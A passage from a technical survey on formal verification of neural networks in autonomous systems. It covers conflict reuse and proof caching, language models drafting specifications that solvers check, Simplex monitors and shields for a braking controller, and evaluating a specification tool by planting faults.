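Like NeuralSAT, the method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* records combinations of ReLU states (on or off) that contain no violation, but it keeps these combinations, called conflicts, for later queries about the same network. Suppose the verifier has ruled out "first ReLU on, second off, third on". If a later search reaches a branch with the first on and the second off, a SAT solver (a program for true-or-false constraints) works out that the third must be off, and the verifier skips the case where it is on.

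Reuse is sound if the later query's inputs and violating outputs all lie within those of the earlier query, because a combination with no violation in the larger set can't have one in the smaller set.

This condition suggests an order for checking related candidates. Suppose three of them require brake commands of at least 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the same inputs. The tool should check 0.6 first, because if that candidate holds, so do the other two. If it fails, the tool can reuse the conflicts from that check when it checks 0.5, because every command below 0.5 is also below 0.6.

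The method was added to Marabou and compared with the ordinary version on three tasks:

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest safe ε for images of digits | 315.6 seconds on average; 160 of 1,000 solved | 233.5 seconds; 185 solved |
| Split hard queries about a spacecraft docking system | 84.1 seconds on average; 489 of 491 solved | 43.9 seconds; 491 solved |
| Find a small set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign decision | 848.5 pixels on average | 844.2 pixels |

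The average speed-ups are 1.35-fold for the digits and 1.92-fold for the spacecraft, while the third task barely improved. These averages cover only the 70 of 1,000 images that produced any conflicts to reuse.

At these rates, the 60 hours would fall to about 44 or 31. But generated specifications may not benefit that much, because the boxes from a decision tree don't overlap, so no query about one box lies within a query about another. The tool could save time only when it has to split a hard box into smaller ones, as in the spacecraft task.

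Other methods reuse the branches of an earlier search. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the cases at the ends of the branches and starts the next, similar query from them, so it doesn't repeat the early splits.

Conflicts do not remain valid after retraining, but the search tree may still be useful. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes methods that use the old network's tree as a template for a new network with the same design and similar weights. The template helps the verifier decide where to split, but the verifier still has to compute new bounds because the old ones apply to the old weights.

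### Knowing when a proof has lapsed

The tool doesn't need to rerun the verifier when nothing relevant has changed. Vehicle's proof cache stores the queries, the verdicts and any counterexamples. It also stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, for the specification and for each network and dataset. Vehicle's "validate" command recomputes the network and dataset hashes and reports an error if they don't match the stored ones. This is far quicker than verification, which can take hours or days, so a team can run it automatically after every change to its software.

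Moving or renaming a file makes the check return an error, even if the file's contents are the same. Vehicle also doesn't detect changes made to a network file during verification, according to its manual, so the tool should work on a locked copy.

The car's own scaling code isn't among the files that the manual lists, so "validate" would miss a change to it. The proposed tool should therefore also store a hash of that code and of any other software between the sensors and the network.

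### Language models propose, other tools check

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), a research agenda for cars, drones and robots that contain large AI models. Language models would draft specifications, tests and translations, and independent programs such as solvers, model checkers and proof assistants would accept or reject them. If a check failed, the model would receive the counterexample and try again.

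Under one proposal, a generated specification must pass syntax and type checks, and it must be possible to satisfy. It must also be traceable to a requirement and consistent with the system's observed behavior. It comes with a record of its source, its assumptions and the checks it has passed. If a regulation changes, engineers could then find every test, proof and monitor that depends on that regulation.

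Under the plan, researchers would start with tasks that have a clear test of correctness, such as consistency checks and the verification of small safety components. They would then combine proofs about components into claims about whole systems. After that, they would certify complete autonomous systems in operation, and finally verify large AI models directly. Chaudhary and colleagues studied networks inside computer systems, which would suit an early stage. These networks are generally small because they have to run efficiently, and their size also makes them easier to verify.

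Zheng and colleagues present an agenda and have not built the whole system. The agenda's central rule is hardest to apply to specifications, because no program can check whether they match what the engineer intended. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a valid formula can misrepresent its source, and they rely on consistency checks, data and human review to reduce that risk, as the proposed tool must also do.

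### Inputs outside the proof

The agenda also adopts the Simplex architecture to handle situations that no proof covers. A monitor checks the running system and switches to a simpler, verified controller when the assumptions behind the proofs no longer hold. For example, if the proof for the braking controller covered closing speeds only up to 40 m/s, the monitor would switch to full braking when two cars approached each other at a combined 50 m/s.

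The monitor should take over only when the specification has a requirement for the input and the proof doesn't cover it. At a gap of 60 m, the specification requires nothing, and sudden full braking could cause an accident. The tool therefore has to give the monitor both the set of inputs that have a requirement and the set covered by the proof. The monitor also depends on the car's sensors, so a wrong distance reading could cause errors in both the monitor and the network.

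A shield corrects individual outputs without switching controllers. For the braking rule, one line of code can raise any command below 0.5 to 0.5 when the gap is at most 20 m and the closing speed is at least 10 m/s. This would correct the 0.4 command at 18 m immediately, with no proof about the network.

For a rule this simple, a shield may well be better than verification. A shield is much less useful for local robustness, since a single decision doesn't reveal what the network would have decided for a slightly different image. Zheng and colleagues add that some properties can't be monitored because they depend on future behaviour or on things the system can't observe. The tool should therefore offer to enforce specifications where possible and prove the rest.

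### How to judge such a tool

Planting known faults and counting how many the tool finds is a better test than counting specifications or proofs, because a generator can produce thousands of specifications that almost any network satisfies.

A tester could plant faults by taking a network that satisfies a trusted set of requirements and changing some of its weights. Some changes will be harmless, and the tester has to exclude those when calculating the tool's detection rate. *AutoReSpec* (2026), which generates specifications for Java programs, filters out altered programs that still behave like the original. For a network, a verifier can check each altered version against the trusted requirements. Suppose 20 of 100 changes are harmless and the tool detects 60 of the other 80. Its detection rate is 75%, but including the harmless changes would give 60%.

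The test also has to include correct networks, since a tool that rejected every network would find every fault. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found false alarms when checking ordinary programs, where faulty specifications caused many correct programs to be classified as inconsistent with their requirements. Language models judged the programs more reliably when they reasoned without writing a formal specification.

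Detecting faults in specifications requires a separate test. A tester could plant faults by changing 20 m to 16 m, replacing "at least" with "exactly", or swapping two inputs. Dai and colleagues combine planted faults with examples of outputs that a specification should accept or reject, which also reveals specifications that are too strict.

Hall and Eiers planted one fault in each of their 64 dialysis requirements. VERIMED detected 63 of the faults by comparing each altered requirement with the original, but a real user has no correct original. All 64 altered sets passed the consistency check, including one that reversed an instruction to disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C. A fair test would hide the originals and count the faults that the remaining checks and the reviewer catch.

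A tester can check the sorting step in the same way, by planting a fault in the scaling, the network or the specification and recording how often the tool correctly identifies which of the three contains it. A wrong answer could lead a developer to retrain a network that has nothing wrong with it.

Finally, the tests have to include the people who approve specifications. Elboher and colleagues considered a large study of industrial users too costly, so their results don't show how often reviewers would approve a wrong box. One useful experiment would give two groups of engineers the same faulty networks and the same number of hours, with one group using the tool and the other writing specifications by hand, and compare how many faults each group found.
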